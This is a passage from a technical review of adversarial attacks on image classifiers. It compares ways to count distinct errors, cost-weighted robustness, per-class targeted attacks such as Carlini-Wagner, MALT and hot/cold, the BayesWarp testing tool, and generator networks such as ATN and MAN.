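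2. Average the copies' output probabilities for the seed input, and do the same for its adversarial version.
3. Measure the difference between the two averages with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when they are identical.
4. Divide by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved.

If the true label is truck and the wrong label is frog, the score is

JS_Δ = (distance between the seed input and its adversarial version) / (average distance between ordinary trucks and ordinary frogs).

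A score near 1 means the alteration affected the copies about as much as replacing a truck with a frog would, which indicates that the attack changed features all the networks use. A score near 0 means the copies' outputs hardly changed, so the attack exploited a bug in the original network.

To check the score, Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not the copies. Training on these examples with random wrong labels gave only 11.3% accuracy on ordinary images, close to guessing. The examples were also fragile, as small random changes such as flipping, cropping or rotating the image restored the true label in 85.7% of cases. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label in 95.1% of cases under the same changes.

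The main result is that the mix of causes depends on the perturbation budget and the training method. For three CIFAR-10 networks, the table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that score below 0.10. Sharpness-aware training, in the third column, favours weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
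|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

In attacks on the ordinary network, small changes to the image mostly exploited bugs, while larger ones almost always used features. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, nearly all the successful attacks on this network used features, but more than a third of those on the adversarially trained network had low scores. A tester who recorded only the wrong labels would miss this difference.

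The best evidence that the two causes are distinct comes from sharpness-aware training, which greatly reduced the share of bugs but did not make the features harder to manipulate. The average L∞ change needed was 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. A developer could therefore remove many errors of one kind while barely reducing the other.

The boundary between the two groups is less clear. Crawford and colleagues think that adversarial examples probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and the share of them classed as bugs depends heavily on the cut-off. For the ordinary network at 1/255, that share rises from 23% with a cut-off of 0.01 to 51% with 0.05 and 64% with 0.10. The score also cannot distinguish one brittle feature from another, so it sorts errors into two broad groups without counting separate causes.

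### Weighting errors by their cost

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, measure robustness with a cost matrix C, which gives more weight to more harmful errors. The entry C_jk is the harm done when an attacker makes the classifier label an input of class j as class k. An entry of zero means the error does not matter.

One of their matrices represents a cheque forger who wants to increase an amount. It sets C_jk to (k − j)² if k is larger than j and to zero otherwise. Of the four errors on digits, the two that turn a 7 into a 1 have a value of 0, 7 → 9 has a value of 4, and 4 → 9 has a value of 25.

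If the matrix contains only zeros and ones, the measure is cost-sensitive robust error. This is the share of relevant inputs for which the tester cannot prove that every error that matters is impossible within the budget. An input is relevant if at least one error on its class has a cost. For other matrices, the measure is robust cost:

robust cost = (1/N) × sum over relevant inputs of (sum of C_yk over every label k that the tester cannot rule out).

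Here N is the number of relevant inputs and y is each input's true class. To "rule out" a label is to prove that no change within the budget can produce it. A proof may fail even when no attack would succeed, so both measures may overstate the danger.

Zhang and Evans first trained an MNIST classifier to resist all errors equally. At an L∞ budget of 0.2, they could not rule out a misclassification for 13.8% of the test digits. The rate varied widely between pairs of digits. They could not rule out misclassification as a 9 for 0.26% of the 1s, or as a 4 for 10% of the 9s.

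They then added a term to the training loss that penalises errors in proportion to their costs. When only mistaking a 4 for a 9 mattered, the share of 4s at risk fell from 10.08% to 1.02%. With the forger's matrix, robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947, while the error rate on unaltered digits rose only from 3.39% to 3.47%.

Robust cost adds up the costs of all the errors that might be possible, but an attacker can cause only one of them at a time on a given input. In the stop-sign example from the previous section, with a budget of 1.25, classifier A has a robust cost of 1 and classifier B has a robust cost of 1 + 10 + 100 = 111, although the worst single error in B costs 100. The sum can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. A classifier with twelve possible errors that cost 10 each has a higher robust cost (120) than a classifier with a single possible error that costs 100. For an attacker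 who gets one attempt and can choose any of these errors, the largest cost is the better measure.

The method of Zhang and Evans works only for fairly small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extend the idea to larger ones. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, has the network label each noisy copy and takes the most common label. If the true label wins, its lead gives a distance within which no attack can change the result:

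r = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_k)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_y is the probability of the true label on a noisy copy, and p_k is the probability of the most common wrong label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on a standard bell curve. Xin and colleagues replace p_k with the probability of the most common wrong label that counts as harmful. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the probabilities are 80% for the true label, 19% for a harmless wrong label and 1% for a harmful one. The usual distance is 0.43, but the distance for harmful errors is 0.79. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker might be able to produce the harmless label but could not produce the harmful one.

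This is a provable lower bound on d_S, the distance to the nearest error in a chosen set S, which the cost matrix defines. In practice, Xin and colleagues estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so their guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

They also tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, weighting the error of mistaking a malignant lesion for a benign one ten times as heavily as the reverse. Their training method achieved a certified cost-sensitive robustness of 34.4%, compared with 21.1% for the best method that did not use such weights. However, the classifier's recall was only 41.3%, so it missed more than half of the malignant lesions even without an attack.

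The main difficulty with a cost matrix is choosing its values. Zhang and Evans say that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious costs and design their own examples. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) also uses arbitrary but plausible values, because real costs may be hard to quantify. A matrix of zeros and ones is easier to justify, since the user only has to decide which errors matter.

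### Cases that divide the criteria

Suppose that a sticker, a shadow and faint noise each make a classifier label a stop sign as "give way". These are one error if a tester groups errors by wrong label or by fault type. They are also one error if the tester groups by consequence and the car responds in the same way each time. The tester should count them as one failure when describing what an attacker can achieve, but should keep examples of all three alterations when planning repairs. The alterations may have different causes, so training the classifier to resist stickers may not protect it against shadows.

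Conversely, one alteration can produce several labels. Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, altered a photograph of a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, so that six ImageNet networks each gave it a different label: bison, balloon, pole, acorn, washbasin and custard apple. Their method extends DeepFool to several networks at once, with a target label for each. It succeeded on every image they tried, even when they chose labels that should have been especially hard to combine.

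Pooling the results would give six wrong labels, but each network made only one error, so the diversity of failures is 1 for each network. The experiment does not show that any of them has six different errors near the image. The pooled count would be useful if six manufacturers each used one of these networks in a car, because a single altered sign could then make the cars behave in six different ways.

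This case also shows a weakness in the score that Crawford and colleagues use. If someone used the method of Megyeri and colleagues to make each of the four copies give a different wrong label, their average output would change greatly. The high score would suggest that the attack had used shared features, despite the different labels. An ordinary attack on one network is unlikely to produce this result by accident, but checking whether the copies give the same wrong label would reveal it.

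Counting wrong labels fails altogether when an alteration changes the true class but not the classifier's answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) described such cases, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called them and the usual adversarial examples "complementary failure modes". Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the two kinds of error as follows, with the size of the change at most ε in both:

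- In a sensitivity error, the classifier's label changes but the true label should stay the same.
- In an invariance error, the true label changes but the classifier's label stays the same.

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but the classifier still reads it as a 3. This is a mistake, but not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a person would now read the image differently.

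Tramèr and colleagues made some of these images by hand and others automatically, by finding a similar training image of another digit and altering the original to resemble it. They then tested a classifier that was proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of the test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On altered digits within that limit, the classifier agreed with human judges on 60% of the automatically made images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but the limit was large enough to allow changes that turned some digits into different ones.

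BayesWarp's measure would give these errors a score of zero because the classifier's label never changes. The fault type would be 5 → 3, but only if someone relabelled the altered image. A standard test keeps the original label, so it would record the answer as correct.

Invariance errors and sensitivity errors also need different remedies. Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist sensitivity errors made more invariance errors. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no existing method improved resistance to invariance errors while preserving resistance to sensitivity errors. A tester should therefore record the two kinds separately, even when an error of each kind has the same true label and the same predicted label.

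Counts of labels, like fooling rates, give a confusion between two dog breeds the same weight as any other error. In another test by Megyeri and colleagues, six networks labelled an altered photograph of an Australian terrier as a Saluki, a borzoi, a black stork, a Saluki, a gorilla and a kuvasz. Five different wrong labels appear here, but Salukis, borzois and kuvaszes are all dogs, so four of the six answers would be acceptable in an application that only has to recognise dogs.

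A count of labels thus depends partly on how finely the makers of a dataset divided its classes. A cost matrix can correct for this by assigning zero cost to confusions between breeds. Zhang and Evans did something similar with CIFAR-10 by counting only errors that classified an animal as a vehicle, which make up 24 of the 90 error types. Training against those errors reduced the share of animal images at risk from 16.67% to 7.42%. An application that identifies dog breeds would need a different matrix, with a nonzero cost for mistaking a Saluki for a borzoi.

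## Aiming at each wrong class in turn

A tester who counts each wrong label as a separate error can search for these errors one at a time. The tester chooses a wrong class, runs a targeted attack until the classifier gives that label, saves the altered image, and returns to the original image to try the next class. This takes nine searches per image for a digit classifier and 999 for an ImageNet classifier.

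### One attack per class

The L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner shows what each search involves. For a target class t, it minimises

||δ||² + c × max(highest logit of any other class − logit of t, 0).

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive until t has the highest logit, then becomes zero and stops affecting the search. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its original label, while a c that is too large makes the change bigger than it needs to be. The attack tries several values of c and uses the smallest one that works.

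The table shows the average L2 size of the changes Carlini and Wagner needed, which gives an idea of how far apart the wrong labels are. The ImageNet figures cover only a sample of the classes.

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The attack reached even the hardest target class on every image, so on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it could produce all nine possible wrong labels from each image. Most of the changes were invisible, although turning a 7 into a 6 left visible marks.

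These networks had no defences, and the attack had no perturbation budget. Even so, the average change for the hardest CIFAR-10 target was 0.51, almost the same as the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget could probably have chosen any of the nine wrong labels for many of the images. The CIFAR-10 figures exaggerate the gap between the easiest and hardest targets, because the network already misclassified about 20% of the images, and the easiest target for those images needed no change.

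In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and pictures from ten AI image generators, each at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For each dataset and resolution, they took the most robust of 16 models and measured how large a change was needed to fool it on 90% of the images, with and without a chosen target class.

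Measured by mean squared error (the average of the squared pixel changes), a targeted attack needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much change as an untargeted one, averaged over targets, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as much for the hardest target. Mean squared error is proportional to the square of the L2 norm, so the L2 ratios are the square roots of these, about 1.5 to 2.0 for the average and 1.7 to 2.5 for the hardest target.

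In practice, the attack could reach every target class from every true class. However, it could make changes of almost any size, so this result does not show that every target class can be reached within a normal limit on perturbation size.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the relative cost of choosing a target disappears as images get larger. Their proof shows that an extra L2 distance of slightly more than

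√(ln(1/V) / π)

is enough, where V is the smallest share of the space of possible images that the classifier assigns to any class. If V is one thousandth, the extra distance is about 1.5. This figure does not grow with the number of pixels, so it becomes negligible if the attacker's L2 budget grows with the size of the image. But it is three times the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

The proof also assumes that the images of each class are spread fairly widely through the space, but the paper's measurements suggest that real classes occupy a tiny part of it, which shrinks as resolution rises. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. The targeted-to-untargeted ratio in the experiments usually fell as resolution rose, but for the AI-generated pictures it was slightly higher at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64.

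### Which classes to try when there are too many

Carlini and Wagner wrote that none of their attacks took longer than a few minutes per image. At one minute per target, trying all 999 wrong ImageNet classes for one photograph would take almost 17 hours.

Faster attacks reduce the computation but do not remove the problem. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count forward passes, which compute the classifier's scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients. A typical targeted attack takes 100 steps with one pass of each type per step, or 200 passes per target. Nine targets need 1,800 passes, and 999 need 199,800.

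For this reason, the targeted attacks in AutoAttack try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, but on ImageNet it leaves 990 untried.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) describes another way to limit the computation. Attackers often restart projected gradient descent several times from different points near the image, in case one run gets stuck. The paper's MultiTargeted attack gives each restart a different target class, so with 20 restarts and nine wrong classes, a tester can try each class twice. With more classes, the tester can target only those with the highest scores. In one illustrative example, an ordinary attack with two restarts succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 100% for MultiTargeted. Aiming at different classes can therefore help even when a tester wants to find only one error.

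The highest-scoring wrong classes are not always the nearest, however. In the four-pixel example from the first section, class B had the second-highest score, but class C was closer to the image under L2 because its score could catch up faster. Melamed and colleagues take this into account by ranking each class k by

(lead of the current class over k) / (length of the difference between their gradients).

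MALT estimates the distance to a wrong class the same way DeepFool does, but calculates it only once, at the unaltered image. It does this for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, then attacks the nine that appear nearest. On two ImageNet photographs that had survived AutoAttack, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

In tests on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on a few more. It needs at most 1,900 passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack.

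Like AutoAttack, MALT stops at the first error. A tester who wanted different errors could instead continue down the list, recording a result for each class. If the tester couldn't attack every class, the ranking would help to choose those most likely to be reachable. It would be less reliable for distant classes, because the gradients may change along the way and a third class may score higher than the target.

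### The hot/cold method

In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) wanted many different adversarial examples per image to use as training data. Their hot/cold method keeps the computation for each targeted search low by calculating a single direction for the target class and searching only along it.

Let h_j be the classifier's logit for class j, y the current class and t the target class. The method builds a list v with one entry per class:

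- v_t = |h_t| for the target, or "hot", class
- v_y = −h_y for the current, or "cold", class
- v_j = 0 for every other class

Suppose an image of a 9 has logits of 12 for 9, 6 for 4 and 3 for 2. To aim at 4, the method puts 6 in the entry for 4 and −12 in the entry for 9. To aim at 2, it puts 3 in the entry for 2 and keeps −12 for 9. The target's entry is the absolute value of its logit, so if the logit for 0 were −2, its entry would be 2, which still pushes the image towards 0.

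Backpropagation then converts this list into a change for each pixel:

η = |h_t| × (gradient of h_t) − h_y × (gradient of h_y).

Adding a small multiple of η to the image tends to raise the target class's logit and lower the current class's. The method adds larger and larger multiples of η until the label changes. If the image is still classified as a 9 at 4η but not at 8η, a binary search tries 6η, then 5η or 7η, to find the smallest multiple that causes an error. The method keeps pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so every result is a valid image.

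This procedure is fast, but it does not usually find the shortest route to the target. Take a linear classifier with two inputs, where the current class has weights (1, 0) and a logit of 4, and the target has weights (0, 1) and a logit of 1. The hot/cold direction is 1 × (0, 1) − 4 × (1, 0) = (−4, 1), and the two classes have equal logits after a move of length 2.47. The shortest route, in the direction (−1, 1), has length 2.12. The hot/cold route is 17% longer because it lowers the current logit much more than it raises the target's.

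Putting so much weight on the current class can also cause a third class to score highest. The search accepts any wrong label, so aiming at nine targets may produce fewer than nine different labels.

The method still produces far more examples than an attack with no target. Rozsa and colleagues compared it with the fast gradient value method, which follows the raw gradient of the loss instead of its sign and gives one adversarial example per image. On MNIST, they collected about 340,000 images by aiming at all nine wrong classes, compared with 37,663 from fast gradient value.

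### How different the altered images look

To judge whether a person would notice a change, Rozsa and colleagues designed the Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score, or PASS. It has two steps:

1. Shift, rotate or tilt the altered image to line it up with the original as closely as possible.
2. Compare the brightness, contrast and structure of the two images in small windows, multiply the three results for each window, and average over the whole image.

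Two identical images score 1. The brightness part of the score is close to 2ab / (a² + b²), where a and b are the average brightness of the two windows, so averages of 0.5 and 0.4 give about 0.98. Because of the alignment step, a slightly rotated digit can score well even though many of its pixels have changed, which would give the change a large L2 norm.

Rozsa and colleagues tested four attacks on the same image of a 9:

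| Attack | New label | PASS | L2 per pixel | L∞ (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 4 | 0.727 | 0.990 | 13 |
| Fast gradient value | 4 | 0.979 | 0.196 | 22 |
| Hot/cold, most similar class | 4 | 0.977 | 0.198 | 22 |
| Hot/cold, second most similar class | 2 | 0.965 | 0.239 | 24 |

The two untargeted attacks used different methods, but both made the classifier label the 9 as a 4. Targeting another class produced a second wrong label, 2. The change that produced the 2 was about 21% larger in L2 norm than the hot/cold change that produced the 4, and its PASS was almost as high.

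The fast gradient sign method has the smallest L∞ norm in the table but by far the lowest PASS. It alters nearly every pixel, including the black background, while the other attacks concentrate on fewer pixels. A tester who limited perturbations by L∞ norm would therefore favour the image that looks least like the original.

In a similar test on a photograph of a goldfish, the network ResNet-152 classified the hot/cold image aimed at the most similar class as a bee, and the one aimed at the 13th most similar class as a cock. The change to the second image was only half as large under L2. The ranking of scores was again a poor guide to distance, although this is a single photograph and the hot/cold method does not find the shortest change for either target.

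PASS has two weaknesses as a test of whether an error is genuine. The tester has to choose a minimum score, and Rozsa and colleagues found that a suitable minimum differs between datasets. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the true label is unchanged, because changing a few pixels can turn one digit into another.

### BayesWarp's search

The attacks above can change every pixel by a different amount, which often creates patterns that would never occur in an ordinary picture. BayesWarp, which Duan, Che and Yang describe in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, makes smoother changes to selected parts of the image. It works as follows:

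1. Compute a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel affects the classifier's answer, and keep the top 10% of pixels.
2. Draw boxes around connected groups of these pixels, merge boxes that overlap or lie close together, and select the most salient boxes, up to a limit of 60% of the image.
3. Lay a coarse grid over the selected region. Each cell has a number that sets how much to brighten or darken it, with gradual transitions between cells.
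4. Take the wrong class with the highest initial probability as the target, and search for grid values that make the classifier favour it over the original class.
5. After a fixed number of trials, return to the seed input and repeat the search with the next most probable class.

BayesWarp uses all the trials for each target, even after it finds an error. It saves every altered image whose label differs from the seed input's, whether or not the new label is the target.

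The grid makes the search much simpler. An ImageNet photograph at the size used here has about 150,000 pixel values, but a 4 × 4 grid has 16 cells. The grid is 2 × 2 for CIFAR-10 and 1 × 1 for MNIST, where a single number brightens or darkens the whole selected region.

To score each trial, BayesWarp uses the target's probability t and the original class's probability o:

score = λt − (1 − λ)o, where λ = t / (t + o).

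Duan, Che and Yang call λ an adaptive weight. They say that it makes the search concentrate on lowering o at first and shift gradually towards raising t. But substituting λ into the formula gives

score = t² / (t + o) − o² / (t + o) = (t² − o²) / (t + o) = t − o.

The weight cancels out, so the score is equal to t − o. With t = 0.1 and o = 0.7, for example, λ is 0.125 and the score is 0.0125 − 0.6125 = −0.6, which is 0.1 − 0.7. Lowering o by 0.01 therefore improves the score as much as raising t by 0.01 at every stage of the search. The difference between the two probabilities is still a sensible thing to increase, but any advantage BayesWarp has must come from the rest of the method.

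BayesWarp decides what to try next using a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested change from the results so far. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives both a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. At each step, BayesWarp generates 32 random adjustments to the grid, chooses the one with the highest μ + σ and runs the classifier on the result.

Suppose one adjustment has a predicted score of −0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has −0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.20. Their totals are −0.25 and −0.20, so BayesWarp tries the second. Its predicted score is lower, but that prediction is much less certain, so the adjustment could turn out to be far better. BayesWarp then updates the surrogate with the result. If the score has barely improved, it also adds random noise to the image to help the search move elsewhere.

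### How many wrong labels BayesWarp found

Duan, Che and Yang tested two networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They picked 100 correctly classified training images from each dataset as seeds and allowed 10,000 altered images per seed. If BayesWarp divides these equally among the wrong classes, each class gets about 1,100 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where there are nine wrong classes, and about 10 on ImageNet, where there are 999.

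They compared BayesWarp with ADAPT, NSGen and SUNTest, three tools that choose changes according to which neurons in the network those changes activate. Each of these tools ran on only two of the three datasets, because some of their rules depend on the network or dataset. The researchers repeated every experiment five times.

BayesWarp found more errors than the other tools in most comparisons. With SmoothGrad, one of three saliency-map methods tested, it found 3,190 errors on the MNIST network LeNet-4, compared with 1,819 for ADAPT. On VGG16, a CIFAR-10 network, it found 4,752, compared with 4,123 for NSGen. It found at least one error for every seed input on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but for fewer than half of the seed inputs on MNIST.

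The table shows the diversity of failures found by this version of BayesWarp and by two reduced versions. One alters the whole image instead of the salient region, and the other replaces the surrogate with random choices.

| Network | Dataset | Full method | Whole image | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 6.2 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 5.2 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
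| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 799.1 | 214.2 | 32.1 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 763.3 | 192.8 | 22.8 |

The full method found close to the maximum of nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and about 80% of the 999 possible wrong labels for VGG19 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures are surprisingly high for a search that changes 16 numbers and has about ten trials per target.

Duan, Che and Yang suggest that the figures are lower for MNIST because fewer classes compete with the correct one on simple digit images. The MNIST search also had only one number to adjust, which may have limited the errors it could produce. The researchers tested the effect of grid size on a CIFAR-10 network but not on MNIST.

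It is also unclear how they averaged the counts. On LeNet-4, BayesWarp found errors for only 47% of the seed inputs. If 6.2 were the average over all the seeds, the successful ones would need about 13 wrong labels each, and only nine exist. The average may therefore leave out seeds with no errors, but then it should never be below 1, and the random version averages 0.8 and 0.7 on the MNIST networks.

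In the ablation, a test with parts of the method removed, BayesWarp found far fewer errors without the surrogate, but the altered images looked almost as similar to the originals as before. Without the salient region, it still found about half as many errors as the full method, but the images were much less similar to the originals. On VGG19, similarity fell from 0.93 to 0.73, where 1 means an image-comparison network treats the two images as identical.

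The random version found 5.0% as many errors as the full method on all six networks, whether the full method had found 3,190 or 5,754. Separate experiments on such different networks would normally give more varied percentages, which makes the result for the surrogate harder to trust. The surrogate may well help, but the size of its effect needs an independent check.

Duan, Che and Yang also compared BayesWarp with AutoAttack, using 10,000 altered images from each. On LeNet-5, BayesWarp found 5.2 wrong labels and AutoAttack found 3.2. The counts were 8.3 and 4.6 on ResNet18, and 763 and 317 on ResNet50. AutoAttack is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it does not search for new labels.

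A targeted attack on each wrong class would be a stronger baseline. Carlini and Wagner's results imply that it would reach all nine wrong labels on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they used different networks. BayesWarp may still have an advantage if a tester wants thousands of smooth, varied changes, but the experiments with it do not show that it reaches more labels than targeting each class in turn would.

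### When a changed label is not a mistake

BayesWarp counts every changed label as an error, even if the new label is correct. Duan, Che and Yang found that 71.3% of its errors had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the seed input, compared with 57.7% for NSGen, 38.1% for SUNTest and 32.4% for ADAPT. Another 7.3% of BayesWarp's errors scored below 0.6.

These scores suggest that most of the images kept their general appearance, but they don't show whether the labels were wrong. If some correct answers were recorded as errors, they could distort the count of distinct labels more than the count of errors, because a single altered image is enough to add a new label.

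BayesWarp also has no perturbation budget in the usual sense. It only restricts pixel values to a range that extends 10% beyond the normal limits. If black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel can take any value from −0.1 to 1.1. A pixel in the selected region could therefore go from black to white, and some altered inputs may not be valid images.

This makes it difficult to compare BayesWarp's counts with standard measures of robustness. Eight wrong labels within an L2 distance of 0.5 would be a serious finding about a CIFAR-10 classifier, but eight with no limit on distance are much less surprising, since a large enough change can turn an image into a genuine example of any class. Reporting the smallest change found for each label would let a tester count the labels within any chosen distance.

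The same question about true labels arises for LATTE, a related tool that needs no access to the classifier's internals. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes how LATTE uses a separate network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images. LATTE moves the seed input's code part of the way towards the code of a real image from another class, then converts the result back into an image. Repeating this for each of the other classes gives a set of inputs altered towards different classes.

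Because the network has learned to produce realistic pictures, the results should look more natural than images with altered pixels. But if LATTE moves an 8 far enough towards a 9, the image becomes a 9, and a classifier that labels it a 9 is correct.

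## Networks trained to produce many different perturbations

Most of the attacks in the previous section start a new search for every image and every target class. A tester with many images can instead train a second neural network, called a generator, to alter them. Training is slow, but afterwards the generator produces each adversarial example in one forward pass. The tester then needs no gradients and has to run the classifier only to check the result.

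### One generator for each wrong label

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate generator for each target class. An Adversarial Transformation Network, or ATN, takes an image x and returns an altered image x′. For target class t, training minimises a loss with two parts:

β × ||x′ − x|| + ||f(x′) − r(f(x), t)||

The first part keeps the altered image close to the original. In the second, f is the classifier's list of probabilities, and r is the list the attacker wants instead. The constant β balances the two parts. Training changes only the generator's weights and doesn't require true labels for the images.

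Baluja and Fischer's r copies the original probabilities, sets the target's to 1.5 times the largest, and rescales the list to add up to 100%. If the classifier gives 70% to A, 20% to B and 10% to C, and the target is C, then C's entry becomes 105%, and rescaling gives 36%, 10% and 54%. C now leads, but A is still ahead of B. The simplest r would put 100% on the target, but they preserved the order of the other classes because an output close to the original should require less change to the image.

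"Adversarial Transformation Networks: Learning to Generate Adversarial Examples" tests three generator designs on MNIST, with ten adversarial transformation networks (ATNs) trained for each design, one per target digit. With the largest β, which keeps the images closest to the originals, the ATNs made the classifier output the target label 62% to 69% of the time. With the smallest β, the rate rose to between 89% and 96%, but the digits were visibly more distorted.

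Baluja and Fischer also passed 1,000 test digits through all ten ATNs of one design, at a middle value of β. All ten succeeded on 283 digits, giving nine wrong labels plus the digit's own. The average success rate per target was 82.5%, so if successes were independent, at most 0.825⁹, or about 18%, of the digits would have yielded all nine wrong labels. The actual rate of 28% suggests that some digits are easy to push towards every class while others are hard to push towards several.

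Carlini and Wagner's slower attack reached all nine labels from every image, though on a different network. An attacker may therefore be able to reach a label that an ATN fails to produce.

On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer trained adversarial transformation networks (ATNs) to make a classifier label photographs as binoculars, soccer ball, volcano or zebra. Networks that redrew the whole photograph succeeded 57% to 92% of the time, while those that only added a perturbation to it succeeded 0% to 86% of the time and almost never got the classifier to answer "volcano".

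The paper describes the results as exceptionally diverse and supports this with example pictures. In one, a few orange dots on a dog's face produce the label "volcano". In another, darker lines on the tarmac under a space shuttle produce "zebra". These alterations look different, but the pictures come from several generator designs and different photographs. One design added nearly the same ghostly piece of a soccer ball to every photograph. The number of ATNs also fixed the number of wrong labels in advance, at four per design for ImageNet.

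### The target label as an input

Training a separate generator for each target class would take 1,000 generators to cover ImageNet. In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) estimate that this would require 120 million training iterations. Their Multi-target Adversarial Network (MAN) needs 280,000 because it uses a single generator that takes both the image and the target label as inputs.

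The generator first converts the image into a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each record where some pattern occurs. The target label starts as a list with a 1 for the target class and a 0 for every other class. Han and colleagues tried two ways to combine them:

- One version copies the label list to every position in the grid, adds it to the stack as extra maps, and mixes everything with a further layer.
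- The other uses a small network to turn the label into one number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, then multiplies each map by its number. Different targets therefore strengthen or weaken different patterns.

The rest of the generator turns the result back into an image. During training, each image gets a random target, and the loss combines the classifier's error on that target with the size of the change.

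Both versions obtained the requested label in more than 98% of cases on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet when tested on the networks used in training. The ImageNet test used ten random targets for each of 5,000 photographs. This is strong evidence that one generator can reach nearly any label, but the perturbations were large. On CIFAR-10, the limit was an L2 norm of about 2.2, more than four times the usual 0.5. Han and colleagues found that the success rate fell at smaller limits, which went down to about 0.43.

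A generator can still save considerable computation. Training MAN on ImageNet took about 18 million passes through the classifier, one forward and one backward for each of about 9 million images processed. A conventional targeted attack on all 999 wrong classes takes 199,800 passes per photograph. By this rough count, the generator saves computation after about 90 photographs, or 180 if a pass through it takes as much computation as a pass through the classifier. A tester who wants only a few labels per photograph would need to attack many more photographs before the generator saved computation.

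More recent generators keep this design but aim mainly to fool networks other than the one used in training. MAN did this poorly on ImageNet, where ResNet-152 gave the target label to at most 2.5% of the images made against VGG16. In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that representing the target as a list of zeros and a single 1 gives no information about what it looks like. A generator called CGNC replaced this list with a numerical summary of the class name from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Liu and colleagues instead use an image-generating model to turn the name into a two-dimensional pattern. They found that earlier generators aiming at "barometer" left out the pointer and the scale markings, which another network might need to recognize a barometer.

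*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds a generator from a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in steps. The paper tests eight ImageNet targets at an L∞ budget of 16/255. Images made against Inception-v3 caused six other networks to output the target label 74% of the time on average, compared with 53% for CGNC and 4% for the best attack that searched image by image. On Inception-v3 itself, Dual-Flow succeeded 90% of the time, while several of the image-by-image attacks exceeded 99%. Generators are therefore a better choice when the target network is hidden than when the tester has full access to it.

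A generator trained for several targets may succeed less often on other networks than one trained for a single target. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate generator for each target, the average success rate rose by 3 percentage points for Dual-Flow and by 17 for CGNC. Han and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the shared generator transferred better than single-target ones after equal training. Neither result shows how well one generator would work for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

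According to *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), existing multi-target generators overfit to the classes they were trained on. The paper's generator takes an image of the target class instead of a label, so a tester can target a class that was absent from training. *GENADA* (2026) uses a trained generator to alter time series rather than photographs.

### Different perturbations from random codes

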